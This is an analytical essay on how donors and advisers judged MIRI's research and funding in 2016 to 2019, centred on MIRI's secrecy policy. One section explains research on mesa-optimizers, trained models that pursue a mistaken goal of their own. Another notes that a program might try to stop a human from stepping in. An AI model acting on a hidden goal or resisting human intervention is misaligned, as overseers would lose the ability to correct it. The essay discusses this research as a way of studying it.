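MIRI's budget is a more serious objection. MIRI spent about 25 times as much as GCRI in 2018, up from about 16 times in 2017, so its research had to be worth far more to offer the same value per dollar. But Larks had recommended MIRI the year before despite a similar gap, and CHAI's 2019 budget was also large, at about $3 million. If MIRI had published another result as good as *Logical Induction*, Larks might have given less because of its budget, but he probably would still have given something.

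Larks also turned down FHI, an open organization, for financial reasons. He thought its research was very good, but it had less room for extra money than CHAI and had to set aside the cost of a researcher's whole contract in advance. MIRI, by contrast, had listed several uses for more money. On the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI (2018) also told donors that professional poker players would match up to $200,000 in gifts to MIRI and Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that encourages poker players to donate. Larks thought this match was, on the face of it, likely to bring in money that MIRI would not otherwise get, but he still declined to donate to MIRI.

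Secrecy alone would probably have been enough for Larks to withhold his recommendation. His argument about abuse applies equally to a small organization with no savings, although refusing to fund such a group would be harder because it might have to close or publish something dangerous. MIRI's wealth made refusal easier, since his donation was unlikely to decide whether the research went ahead.

MIRI's fundraiser still passed its first target, raising $946,981 from 345 donors. The previous December's fundraiser had raised $2.5 million, but that year was exceptional, so the drop does not show how many other donors objected to the secrecy.

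## The 2019 review: a second refusal and the replies to it

In December 2019 Larks declined to donate to MIRI for the second year in a row, although he had just called one of its papers excellent. This makes 2019 a better test than 2018 of how much MIRI's secrecy mattered to him. In 2018 he had found almost no new work to credit, and that alone might have lost MIRI his recommendation. In 2019 MIRI still kept most of its results private, but donors could read two substantial papers. Readers of the review argued about whether MIRI deserved their money anyway.

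### A trained model with a goal of its own

The paper Larks praised was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Evan Hubinger wrote with four others, including MIRI's Scott Garrabrant. It is about trained systems that pursue goals of their own, as opposed to those that are only bundles of learned habits. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, an Astral Codex Ten post for general readers, illustrates the second kind with a program that sorts pictures into dogs and cats. The program processes the features of an image and returns a label. It does not plan how to find the answer, just as an insect does not plan when it tries to mate with anything that has a red dot on it.

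But training might also produce a network that works like a planner, considering different actions and picking the one that best serves its goal. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a "mesa-optimizer", because it is an optimizer created by another optimizer, the training process. The reference entry *Mesa Optimization* gives humans as an example. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but it produced people, who make their own plans and seldom aim to have as many children as possible.

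To see the danger, suppose designers train a program to escape from mazes where the exit is always a green door. The program learns to compare possible routes before moving and take the shortest one to the green door. In training, it does exactly what the designers want. They then put it in a maze where the exit is red and the green door leads to a cupboard, and it plans the shortest route to the cupboard. A program that relied on habits might wander around the new maze, but this one is still good at planning and has the wrong goal.

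The paper distinguishes three goals that are easy to confuse in a case like this. The designers score the program on reaching the exit, but the program searches for routes to the green door. Someone who saw only its behaviour in training could attribute either goal to it, because both lead to the same actions there.

Larks noted the paper's argument that varied environments make mesa-optimizers more likely. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum version of part of the paper, contrasts tic-tac-toe with human survival on the savanna. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a planner, but planning does seem to have helped humans survive on the savanna. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hubinger explained that search is a relatively simple procedure that generalizes very well. A program that relied on habits might need new ones for every kind of maze,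 but the same method of trying out routes works in all of them.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* conceded that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, because neural networks are hard to interpret and "optimizer" has no general, precise definition. A later critic thought the paper assumed too readily that a trained network, however messy, has something like an ordinary program at its core. Larks called the paper "necessarily theoretical", so he was again praising an argument he could not check against an experiment.

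He also described the paper's main idea loosely, calling a mesa-optimizer a "sub-agent" of an optimizer and comparing it to a subsidiary that its parent company rewards for making profits. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a mesa-optimizer is not a sub-agent, just a trained model that carries out a search. The difference matters because a parent company can keep adjusting its subsidiary's rewards, whereas people may use a trained network long after training has stopped. Larks's other analogy, evolution and humans, avoids this problem. A non-expert can evidently recognize an important paper without getting its central definition quite right, and Larks's readers could correct him because they had access to the paper too.

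The idea had developed in public over several years. Earlier writers called such systems "optimization daemons". An article about them appeared on Arbital, the start-up whose ties to MIRI had bothered Larks in 2016, and Jessica Taylor wrote two posts about them while she worked at MIRI. In 2017 Larks had asked MIRI to turn its informal posts into papers that outsiders could judge, and this paper is an example. But MIRI was already preparing the paper when it announced the secrecy policy, so the paper was weak evidence of how much MIRI would publish later.

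### Learning without fatal mistakes

The second paper was Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error, works badly when some errors are permanent. A program may need to try new actions to find the best one, but if it tries everything, it will eventually do something fatal. Larks mentioned AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, which might drop an anvil on its own head because it does not treat itself as part of the world.

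Kosoy's solution is to let a human act in the program's place when it is unsure. Suppose a machine has ten buttons, of which one destroys it and another earns the largest reward. A program that first presses a button at random has a 10 percent chance of destroying the machine. Suppose instead that a human takes the first 20 turns, never presses the fatal button and presses the best one a fifth of the time. There is then a 99 percent chance that the program has seen the best button and can take over. It loses some reward during those 20 turns, but the loss does not grow afterwards. Kosoy proved a limit on the loss in a much more general setting.

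Larks did not call this paper excellent. He found the proof "a bit hard to follow", so he could not tell how much the program might lose in practice. He also pointed out that the method gives no protection if the program tries to stop the human from intervening.

Kosoy has described herself as a MIRI research associate who receives money from MIRI but is not an employee and does not know its secrets. Her paper was therefore part of what MIRI's donors paid for, but they could learn almost nothing from it about the quality of the undisclosed research.

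### Two philosophers and a journal

Two academic philosophers had meanwhile criticized functional decision theory, MIRI's theory of how an agent should choose. Wolfgang Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and in December 2018 he explained on his blog why the journal had rejected it. William MacAskill of Oxford published a critique in September 2019.

In MacAskill's best-known example, you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 and the left-hand one is free. A predictor who is almost never wrong has put a bomb in the left-hand box if she expected you to take the right-hand one, and you find a note from her saying that the bomb is there. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box, because people disposed to take it almost never find a bomb in it and so save $100. MacAskill thought that a theory must be wrong if it recommends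 taking a box that you know contains a bomb.

Larks replied that this nearly assumes an answer to an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if she expects you to leave an open box containing $1,000. Taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, but people who take only the closed box usually end up far richer. Larks seems to have thought that anyone who leaves the $1,000 for that reason should also accept the theory's advice about the bomb. That does not follow, because in Newcomb's problem you do not know what is in the closed box. Some people would leave the $1,000 because doing so is a sign that the million is there, but would still avoid a bomb they knew about.

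Schwarz also faulted the scholarship. He argued that the new theory might be a special case of causal decision theory, as some philosophers understand it, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had attacked weak versions of rival theories. Larks thought most of the two philosophers' objections to the theory were mistaken, and he counted this in MIRI's favour. But he was convinced that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they criticized, and he suspected that secrecy had since isolated them further.

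Schwarz's judgement is more reliable than Larks's. Larks was not a philosopher and had admired MIRI's work for years, so his rejection of the objections is weak evidence that the theory is right. Schwarz knew the literature well and was well placed to notice what MIRI had overlooked.

MIRI suggested that Larks mention some evidence on the other side. *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in its field, had recently accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Abram Demski of MIRI had also commented on MacAskill's critique in such detail that Larks listed him as a co-author, which two LessWrong readers found odd. MIRI was still debating its published theories with academics. But the paper dated from 2017, and outside referees could not point out gaps in work that MIRI kept private.

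### MIRI's own account of a slow year

In its annual summary, MIRI told supporters that its research had gone more slowly in 2019 than it had expected. Larks gave this little weight. He thought organizations' reports of their own success differ mainly because some organizations are more optimistic or better at selling themselves than others.

One LessWrong reader, who had recommended donating to MIRI for several years, found the admission reassuring. The reader thought that outsiders would have had more reason to worry if Nate Soares had announced that everything was going well, and that a somewhat negative report did not look like an attempt to mislead anyone. Another reader pointed out that Larks had not called the statement worrying, only uninformative about MIRI's progress.

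Both Larks and MIRI's supporter had a point. A group that exaggerated to attract money would be less likely to admit to a slow year, so the statement is some evidence of honesty. But "slower than expected" depends on what a group expected. A group that expected ten results and got six would be disappointed, while one that expected two and got three would be pleased, despite achieving half as much.

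One of the explanations Larks had suggested for MIRI's silence was that it was hiding wrongdoing. A frank report of slow progress makes that less likely and, if anything, makes it more likely that MIRI had nothing worth publishing.

### Six million dollars a year

MIRI was spending much more than it had at the time of Larks's first review. The table compares the spending reported in the reviews with the number of works Larks discussed under MIRI each year.

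| Year | Spending ($ million) | Works discussed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 2017 | 1.90 | 6 |
| 2018 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 2019 | 6.00 | 2 |
| 2020 (planned) | 6.80 | – |

MIRI's spending more than tripled in three years while the number of works fell by four-fifths. The count is crude because it gives a theorem and a popular dialogue equal weight and omits MIRI's contributions to papers led by other organizations. But no plausible adjustment would reverse the trend. If MIRI was still good value in 2019, most of that value must have been in research that donors could not see.

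A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what MIRI was spending its money on. Assuming MIRI had 18 staff, the reader calculated that it spent about $333,000 on each. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it now had 30, which lowers the figure to $200,000. Most of the increase in spending since 2017 came from doubling the staff. They agreed that pay and related costs would average roughly $142,000 per employee in 2020. MIRI also expected about $800,000 in general costs, a little over half of it for rent. A year earlier, MIRI had told donors that it would spend at most $5.5 million in 2019, but the chief operating officer now expected the total to be higher.

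MIRI was quite open about money. It published audited accounts, and donors could find out what it paid in rent and ask follow-up questions. This information can reveal waste or fraud, but it could not show whether MIRI's researchers were making progress.

### The decision

Larks wrote that his opinion of the secrecy policy had not changed significantly, and he briefly repeated the case for and against it. He added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important. But he thought many talented, reclusive teams in history had spent years on something pointless.

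Larks also discussed *The AI Timelines Scam*, an essay in which Jessica Taylor argued that people who expect powerful AI soon also tend to favour secrecy, which makes their work hard for outsiders to check. He agreed that secrecy is "a great cover for mediocrity", but objected to the word "scam" because a completely honest researcher who had discovered something dangerous would have to be secretive too.

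In his encoded decision, he again praised MIRI's past work and again gave its lack of disclosure as the main reason for not donating. His second reason was that MIRI already had "a quite large budget". He did not mention *Risks from Learned Optimization* there, so readers could not tell how much the paper had counted in MIRI's favour.

Larks planned to give to CHAI again. He also chose Ought, a nonprofit testing whether people could answer hard questions by dividing them into small, separate tasks. He thought both were among the few places where donors could directly fund technical safety research. He also intended to donate to the Long-Term Future Fund for the first time, mainly because it supported small projects that individual donors could not fund themselves. He would have to rely on the fund managers' judgement, but they published their reasons for making grants, which Larks had read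 and sometimes disagreed with.

GCRI makes the most revealing comparison with MIRI, because Larks gave GCRI the benefit of the doubt about papers he had not seen but did not do the same for MIRI. GCRI had planned to expand in 2019 and had hired a second full-time employee, but it produced less than before. It explained that some papers were due out soon and that it had put quality ahead of quantity. Larks decided to donate in case bad timing was to blame, though he "definitely" wanted to see more the following year.

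Scale partly explains the difference, since GCRI spent $250,000 in 2019, about a twenty-fourth of MIRI's budget. But donors could also test GCRI's explanation. If GCRI's papers had not appeared by the end of 2020, Larks could stop giving. MIRI had set no date for releasing its private results, and might never release some of them.

MIRI's fundraiser that winter raised $601,120, including matching funds, from more than 250 donors, according to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). That was more than a third less than the previous winter's total, but the drop is weak evidence that donors followed Larks's advice, because a charity's income can change from year to year for many reasons.

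### Judging MIRI by its public papers

The researcher who compared private research to management costs received money from MIRI but said that the secrecy policy did not directly affect them. They published the vast majority of their work and did not pursue ideas that seemed likely to increase risk. They kept private mostly early-stage ideas. Another commenter said that their work at MIRI was public.

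The researcher thought it fair to judge organizations by their public output alone. For MIRI, this means asking whether that output was worth its entire budget. Larks's own verdicts give a rough answer. He called two of CHAI's 2019 papers excellent and one of MIRI's. CHAI spent $2 million that year and MIRI spent $6 million, so MIRI would have needed five more excellent papers to match CHAI's rate of one per $1 million.

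"Excellent" is an imprecise measure, and one paper might be worth six others. *Risks from Learned Optimization* would have been the best candidate, since it gave researchers a new set of concepts. Still, a donor who followed the researcher's rule, which ignored secrecy, would probably also have refused MIRI for being too expensive. Although Larks gave lack of disclosure as his main reason, the 2019 verdict therefore doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy.

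Donors also cannot learn anything about the private work from the rule, because MIRI chose which results to release. It might have published its safest results and withheld the most important ones, or published only the few that had turned out well.

### Whether anyone had checked the open work

A long-time MIRI supporter on LessWrong doubted that secrecy had deprived donors of much scrutiny, because most of academia and industry had ignored MIRI's work when it was open. A few people had engaged with it, including Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai, an independent thinker whose writing Larks also reviewed. But Christiano and Dai had mostly said that they did not understand why the approach would succeed. The supporter thought they could hardly have become much more critical without proving that it would fail.

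Another reader replied that Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI's research and made a large donation because it liked *Logical Induction*. The supporter agreed but recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought MIRI's earlier work "pretty terrible". One participant also linked to notes by Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey, who gave this kind of research around a 10 percent chance of being very helpful.

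These examples show that outsiders rarely checked MIRI's work, but their checks mattered. One expert's favourable review had helped MIRI get a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy. Because Yudkowsky and Soares had submitted their theory to a journal, Schwarz could tell MIRI that it had misread rival theories. The supporter was right that few of MIRI's papers attracted this much attention, so the policy ended less scrutiny than one might suppose.

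But the possibility of a check has some value even when nobody carries it out. Researchers who expect to publish have to write out their assumptions and proofs in full, and they may find their own mistakes as they do it. MIRI lost some of this discipline when it stopped preparing most of its results for publication. Its supporter accepted part of the argument and wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the following years, so that evaluations like Open Philanthropy's could continue.

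### Trusting MIRI's judgement

The supporter had never relied much on MIRI's technical papers, which they found "mostly just very confusing". They trusted MIRI because of its general outlook. It had recognized AI as a threat to humanity's survival when academics had not, and the philosophy behind this seemed coherent. The supporter expected MIRI's leaders to think just as sensibly about questions that outsiders understood less well. *Embedded Agency*, the 2018 series of posts, had finally made the purpose of the technical research clear to the supporter.

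This kind of trust is useful for judging a secretive group because the evidence for it remains public. MIRI's early warnings about AI were no less impressive after it stopped publishing theorems. But noticing an important problem and solving it take different abilities. The first doctor to recognize that a new disease is spreading may have no idea how to cure it. The supporter's argument is a good reason to listen to MIRI about which problems matter, but a much weaker reason to believe that its unpublished mathematics or software was working.

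Later events also can't easily correct this kind of trust. If MIRI's secret programme had failed completely, its outlook would have seemed as coherent as before, and a donor who relied on that outlook would have kept giving. Even the supporter had needed a public explanation, *Embedded Agency*, to understand the purpose of the technical work.

The supporter offered more direct evidence that MIRI's silence did not mean it had no results. MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to publish *Logical Induction*, so in at least one case its silence had concealed a real and important result. This shows that MIRI worried about publication before it adopted a general policy. But outsiders know of the case only because MIRI eventually published the result. If MIRI had also kept quiet about projects that failed, outsiders could not count them.

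Soares had also reported that the new approach had solved the original version of the problem of how an agent can trust its successor, which MIRI had worked on since before 2014. The supporter believed him but allowed that the solution might be less useful than MIRI had hoped. The news was encouraging for donors who already trusted Soares, and they could look up the problem. But it was little help to Larks, who wanted to judge research without taking the researchers' word for it. The supporter wanted MIRI to publish this result too.

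The supporter teased Larks for worrying in one paragraph that MIRI had no good research and in the next that it was hiding the field's best research. The two worries are compatible, because Larks did not know which was true. Secrecy could do harm in either case, by letting donors waste money on poor research or by keeping good research from other researchers.

The supporter also had doubts about the policy, which they thought was bad for recruitment and for public discussion of AI risk. They still relied on MIRI's annual reports and its few explicit results to follow the research. They wrote that without the admission of slow progress, they would have found it hard to plan around MIRI for the next five years or so. They feared learning at the end that MIRI had realized years earlier that the research was "doomed".

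## Other recommenders, funds and donors who judged MIRI

Other people advised donors about MIRI in these years, and few of them relied on its papers as much as Larks did. Staff at Open Philanthropy suggested MIRI to individual donors in 2016, 2017 and 2019. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which tries to prevent extreme suffering in the far future, recommended it in 2018. They mostly cited MIRI's general approach, its need for money and the opinions of people they trusted. MIRI's decision to stop publishing most of its results removed little of this evidence, and neither the foundation in 2018 nor Open Philanthropy's staff in 2019 mentioned the secrecy.

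### Five lists for individual donors

Open Philanthropy does its research for large institutional donors, but some individuals asked whether it had come across charities they might support. It published a list of staff suggestions in 2015 and a new list in each of the next four years.

| Year | Who suggested MIRI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nobody | No section on AI |
| 2016 | Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead | Ready to use more money; a distinctive, pessimistic view of the problem |
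| 2017 | Dewey and Beckstead | As in 2016, with a better track record |
| 2018 | Nobody | No section on AI |
| 2019 | Claire Zabel, for a committee | A good option for donors who already believe in MIRI's approach |

With every list, Open Philanthropy warned that the suggestions were reasonably strong options in causes its staff knew about, but not necessarily the best use of a donor's money. In 2015, for example, Alexander Berger suggested two policy groups but gave his own money to GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy also said each time that the explanations were short and informal, and that it did not expect them to persuade anyone who didn't already trust the person making the suggestion. In 2019 it added that the suggestions did not necessarily represent its overall view, and that it no longer published all the relevant relationships between its staff and other organizations.

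The lists also covered only the funding gaps that Open Philanthropy had left. When its staff wanted to fill a gap, they usually recommended a grant for the full amount, so individual donors had nothing to add. The lists could therefore include a charity the staff had doubts about every year and never include one they admired without reservation.

### Why a missing name means little

The suggestions on the 2015 list matched Open Philanthropy's own priorities poorly. Its staff ranked AI above nuclear weapons as a cause, but nobody suggested an AI group. Beckstead suggested a nuclear weapons charity, the Ploughshares Fund, without having investigated how it would use more money.

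A charity's absence from the list is only weak evidence against it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the staff consider 100 charities, of which 40 are good enough to deserve an individual donor's money. Open Philanthropy fully funds 20 of the 40, nobody gets round to writing about another 10, and the other 10 appear on the list. Of the 90 charities left off, 30 are good. A donor who knew only that a charity was missing would put the chance that it was good at 33 percent, compared with 40 percent before seeing the list.

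Full funding does not explain MIRI's absence, because Open Philanthropy aimed to provide only about half of MIRI's budget. But FHI and CHAI were also missing in 2018. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before Nate Soares, wrote the long-term future section of the Open Philanthropy list. He explained that several of the best opportunities he had seen in earlier years now had less room for more funding, partly because Open Philanthropy had supported them. He did not name them, but MIRI may have been one, since he had donated to it in 2016.

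For his own giving, Muehlhauser planned to look for small, one-off opportunities that he was unusually well placed to notice, such as buying a laptop for a promising person he knew well who was short of money. He also gave through funds that choose grants on donors' behalf.

GiveWell staff gave similar reasons that year in *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2018* (2018). Elie Hassenfeld wrote that he had asked Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, about opportunities to improve the long-term future, and afterward believed that Open Philanthropy and other donors were already covering most of the promising ones. Amar Radia thought that organizations working on the long-term future were not short of money. Neither mentioned MIRI or its secrecy policy.

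Some of Open Philanthropy's staff may still have left MIRI off their 2018 list because of its secrecy. The list doesn't show whether that was the reason, so donors should not have counted it as a second refusal alongside Larks's.

### What Dewey and Beckstead saw in MIRI

Dewey, who had studied MIRI's research agenda closely, suggested MIRI for the 2016 Open Philanthropy list mainly because it could quickly use more money to work on risks from advanced AI. He knew of very few organizations that could do this, and of none so fully focused on catastrophic risks from AI.

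He also valued MIRI's pessimism. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents were unusually likely and safety measures unusually hard to get right, and he wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might have underestimated MIRI's research. If so, donations could be very valuable, because traditional funders were less likely to support this research than most other kinds. MIRI had also done good in ways Open Philanthropy would not have predicted, and it might do so again.

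None of these reasons is praise for a particular result. Dewey repeated Open Philanthropy's "strong reservations" about MIRI's past research, including its impression that progress had been limited and that other research directions had more potential. He thought MIRI was unusually good at focusing on what it believed would be most effective, but he disagreed with its judgement about what that was. His recommendation was therefore mixed, since MIRI's focus would not help if it was working on the wrong problem.

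Dewey's last reason was that MIRI's research might soon improve, because some of its staff were turning to machine learning. Larks was worried about the same change. MIRI cut back its machine learning work in 2017, which ended both Dewey's hope and Larks's worry.

Dewey asked individual donors to make their own judgements rather than treat Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant as decisive evidence. He expected Open Philanthropy to give MIRI the same amount the following year and to raise or lower its support after that, but it more than doubled its annual support in 2017.

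Beckstead, who worked with Dewey at Open Philanthropy, had largely the same reasons but was more enthusiastic. He ranked MIRI ahead of FHI, where he had once worked, because he thought MIRI had the larger funding gap. As he understood it, MIRI wanted to hire at least a couple of promising researchers on trial but could not afford to.

Beckstead also relied on other people's opinions. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, whom he trusted greatly on AI risk, had argued that Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI should have been larger. He disclosed that both had some connection to MIRI. Other people he trusted were very unenthusiastic about MIRI's work, and he warned that they would probably be less vocal in public.

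This warning matters to anyone who judges a charity by published opinions. Suppose three experts admire its research and seven do not. If two admirers and only one sceptic write about it, readers will see two opinions in favour and one against.

Beckstead also gave an unusual reason for giving MIRI more money. His views on AI risk had moved closer to Eliezer Yudkowsky's over time, he would not be surprised if they moved further, and he thought more funding was a suitable response to the changes he anticipated. This is partly reasonable, because someone who sees an even chance that his confidence in an idea will rise from 40 to 80 percent, and otherwise expects it to stay at 40, should already be 60 percent confident. But someone can agree with Yudkowsky about the danger without believing that MIRI's mathematics will reduce it, and only the second belief is a reason to fund the mathematics.

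MIRI (2016) listed Dewey, Beckstead and Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI among its external endorsements that winter. Dewey's and Beckstead's endorsements were not fully independent, since the two worked for the same organization and Beckstead had said that his reasoning was largely Dewey's. All three recommended MIRI while expressing doubts about its research.

### Less reason to prefer MIRI in 2017

In the 2017 list, Dewey suggested a fund, academic research, FHI, CHAI and finally MIRI. He did not say whether the order was a ranking. For MIRI he only referred readers to what he, Beckstead and Open Philanthropy had already written.

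Dewey had new evidence about CHAI. A leading machine learning conference had chosen its paper *Inverse Reward Design* for an oral presentation, and he knew of no AI safety paper that mainstream researchers had received better. CHAI's researchers also reported that many applicants to Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI mentioned safety as a possible research topic. Donors who could not follow the mathematics could check where a paper had appeared, although mainstream interest is imperfect evidence of value, especially for research on problems that the mainstream neglects.

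In Open Philanthropy's 2017 list, Beckstead wrote that he no longer had much of a preference between FHI and MIRI, and that he now saw fewer differences in how much extra money they could use. He was more impressed than before with both organizations' track records, including their success in attracting talented people. This was probably one reason he now tentatively favoured AI safety over promoting effective altruism. He added that some of his friends had reached similar conclusions, though he wasn't sure if they had the same reasons.

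Larks's 2017 review did not compare MIRI with FHI. Beckstead knew both organizations well and could not rank one above the other, so MIRI's place in that review may have been partly due to FHI's absence.

### A committee's two conditions

In 2019, the year of Larks's second refusal, Claire Zabel suggested MIRI on behalf of an Open Philanthropy committee. The committee handled organizations in or close to the effective altruism movement whose work was unusually intangible or hard to assess. It also suggested FHI, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Global Priorities Institute and Ought.

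Zabel treated MIRI and Ought differently from the other organizations. The committee thought FHI, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism were reasonable choices for anyone convinced by the case for improving the long-term future. It thought donors to MIRI or Ought probably also had to find the case for reducing risks from advanced AI plausible and the organization's particular approach worth supporting. The committee found MIRI and Ought "fairly compelling donation opportunities" for people who believed both.

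The condition about MIRI's approach leaves donors to do most of the evaluation themselves. Larks accepted that AI was dangerous but could not tell whether MIRI's undisclosed research was worth supporting, and the committee's advice helped only people who had already decided that it was. He planned to give to Ought that year, so of the two organizations to which these conditions applied, he and the committee disagreed only about MIRI.

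Zabel also said that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund such organizations completely because they might come to depend on it too heavily, particularly when it did not plan to put a matching amount of effort into evaluating them. It thought that other donors were interested in these organizations and "fairly well-positioned" to evaluate them, and that different funders would notice different things.

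This policy is sensible for an organization that publishes its work, but it fits MIRI less well. By 2019 most of MIRI's other donors could not see the research they funded. Some of them may have given because Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors had looked at MIRI and approved. If Open Philanthropy relied partly on other funders to notice problems, and those funders relied on Open Philanthropy, each would have trusted the other's checking more than it deserved.

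### MIRI as insurance against the worst outcomes

The Effective Altruism Foundation, unlike the others, recommended MIRI as a way to reduce "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *Donation Recommendations 2018* (2018) was written for donors who put this goal first. The foundation thought the victims would most likely be digital minds. It therefore cared less about preventing human extinction than most people in the field did, and more about preventing futures worse than extinction.

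The foundation thought that very good futures were about 100 times as likely as very bad ones. Whether a donor should concentrate on the bad ones then depends on how bad they are, assuming that both are equally easy to influence. If a very bad future is ten times as bad as a very good one is good, it counts for a tenth as much after adjusting for its lower probability, and if it is a thousand times as bad, it counts for ten times as much. The foundation accepted that many people reject the view that suffering deserves special weight, and it meant its advice for those who hold that view.

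For these donors, the foundation considered MIRI's work on agent foundations the approach to AI safety most likely to produce safeguards against the very worst outcomes, but it did not explain how. It also said that technical research to make conflicts between AI systems less likely would reduce such risks more directly than persuading people to care about digital minds. Critch's 2016 theorem about programs that cooperate might appeal to a donor with this concern. But Larks had taken it partly as a warning about unfriendly AI systems, so its value to a donor depends on whether they fear such systems fighting more than cooperating.

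The foundation also believed that MIRI had considerably more room for funding than other organizations in its field. In the same year, Muehlhauser thought that several of the best opportunities had less room than before, and Larks cited MIRI's large reserves as a further reason not to donate. These views do not strictly contradict each other, because MIRI had large reserves but also planned to expand quickly. The foundation seems to have considered how much MIRI might eventually spend, while Larks considered how soon it would need the money.

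The argument about safeguards covered only part of what a donation to MIRI would pay for. The foundation did not mention MIRI's undisclosed software research, which would also receive some of the money.

The foundation's first choice was itself, not MIRI, because nobody knew which projects would reduce s-risks and it thought more research on that question was the most urgent need. For donors who preferred to support others, it recommended its own grantmaking fund, which it considered more flexible than MIRI and whose priorities included decision theory and fail-safe designs for AI. It suggested MIRI to donors who would rather choose a specific organization than a fund.

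The fund had previously been called the REG Fund, after Raising for Effective Giving, the foundation's project for poker players. A matching offer added a dollar for each dollar donated to the fund, and the foundation thought this probably made donating to the fund better than donating to the foundation itself without a match. Poker players also matched some donations to MIRI that year, so the offer was a weaker reason to prefer the fund to MIRI.

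### Letting someone else decide

Several Open Philanthropy staff members avoided choosing between organizations. In both 2016 and 2017, Beckstead mainly advised people who already knew where they wanted to give to do so, if more thought or better advice would not change their minds. He advised others to let someone better informed choose for them, or to enter a donor lottery if they did not know whom to trust.

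In a donor lottery, many people pool their donations and one of them wins the right to decide where all the money goes. If 100 people put in $1,000 each, everyone has a 1 percent chance of directing $100,000, so each person still directs $1,000 on average. But only the winner has to do the research. If a careful decision takes 50 hours, the group spends 50 hours instead of 5,000. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who entered a lottery in 2017, thought lotteries should be a strong default choice for small donors. She added that a larger sum can pay for things a small gift cannot, such as a particular new employee.

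People who trusted Beckstead could give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which he managed in 2017. Dewey gave his own long-term future donations to this fund, though he had also suggested MIRI and three other options to his readers. He thought money went further when one person with time and experience gave it out in larger amounts, talked to the recipients and helped new projects develop.

Morgan Davis, Open Philanthropy's grants manager, put 75 percent of that year's donation into the fund. In Open Philanthropy's 2017 account of staff members' own giving, Davis described being tempted to give to an organization that helped university researchers with administration, having seen at work how hard university bureaucracies could be to deal with. But Davis happened to know this through the job, and it did not show that the organization's need was greater than anyone else's. Davis compared the temptation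 to playing the stock market when a mutual fund would often do better. Beckstead knew far more than Davis did about the work, plans and funding gaps of MIRI, FHI and the other candidates.

Davis's argument is a good one for donors with little time. When research is secret, though, handing the decision to someone else helps only if that person can see more than the donor can. It also makes recommendations less independent than they look. In 2017, donors who followed Beckstead's suggestions, gave to the Long-Term Future Fund or copied Dewey's own donation were all relying largely on Beckstead's judgement, so if he was wrong about MIRI, they could all have made the same mistake.

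### Cotton-Barratt's case for MIRI

Owen Cotton-Barratt decided to give to MIRI for the first time in 2016 and explained his reasons at length. Bensinger (2016), in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*, recommended the explanation to potential donors who wanted an outside perspective. MIRI was then still trying to close a $160,000 funding gap. Cotton-Barratt disclosed that he knew several MIRI staff personally. He had read a fraction of MIRI's published work and discussed its research with MIRI researchers several times over about three years.

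His opinion of MIRI's approach had hardly changed. He still thought it was not obviously what AI safety needed, but no other research agenda convinced him either, so he wanted the field to try several. A few years earlier, he had thought it was more urgent to involve mainstream AI researchers, which MIRI was not well suited to do. By 2016, other groups were doing this and growing fast. MIRI's kind of research was becoming a smaller share of the field, so he saw more value in adding to it.

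The other groups also seemed short of suitable people, while MIRI had candidates and had just missed its fundraising target. Cotton-Barratt guessed that, for someone giving money rather than labour, this consideration favoured MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20, though he was very unsure of the figure.

Suppose that a year of research at another group is worth three times as much as a year at MIRI, but that a dollar buys ten times as much additional research at MIRI. A donation to MIRI then does about 3.3 times as much good. With a factor of 5 instead of 10, it does about 1.7 times as much. If the other group's research is worth ten times as much as MIRI's, a donation to MIRI does half as much good as one to the other group at a factor of 5, and twice as much at a factor of 20. Cotton-Barratt's range is therefore wide enough to reverse the decision for a donor who is sceptical of MIRI's research.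 His argument also depended on MIRI's shortage of money in 2016, and it became much weaker when MIRI received a lot of donations a year later.

Cotton-Barratt disagreed with Open Philanthropy about MIRI's progress and called its comparison of MIRI to an unsupervised graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He thought that making a vague problem precise could be an important achievement even if the solution then turned out to be easy, and he suspected that Open Philanthropy had focused more on solutions. He also thought it was easier to make quick progress in an established field than to lay the foundations of a new one. He knew the mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented, which he considered a much higher standard than Open Philanthropy's wording implied.

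He was impressed by a MIRI paper that gave a theoretical foundation for classical game theory. Open Philanthropy had left the paper out of its review, perhaps because one of its technical advisors was a co-author. As with Larks, he and Open Philanthropy may have disagreed partly because they read different papers.

Cotton-Barratt did not follow all of the reasoning behind MIRI's choices, even after talking to its researchers. He took their failure to explain it as evidence against them, because natural, correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. But he had also seen them try repeatedly to convey something and succeed more than a year later, so at least once they had been right about something important before they could explain it clearly. He had once thought decision theory had little to do with AI safety, and he now saw ways it could matter.

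A donor without such contacts could not have learned this from MIRI's papers. Private conversations can also continue after an organization stops publishing, although they become less useful if researchers aren't allowed to discuss their main work. But other people can't check these conversations, so Cotton-Barratt's readers had to trust both his judgement and his account of them.

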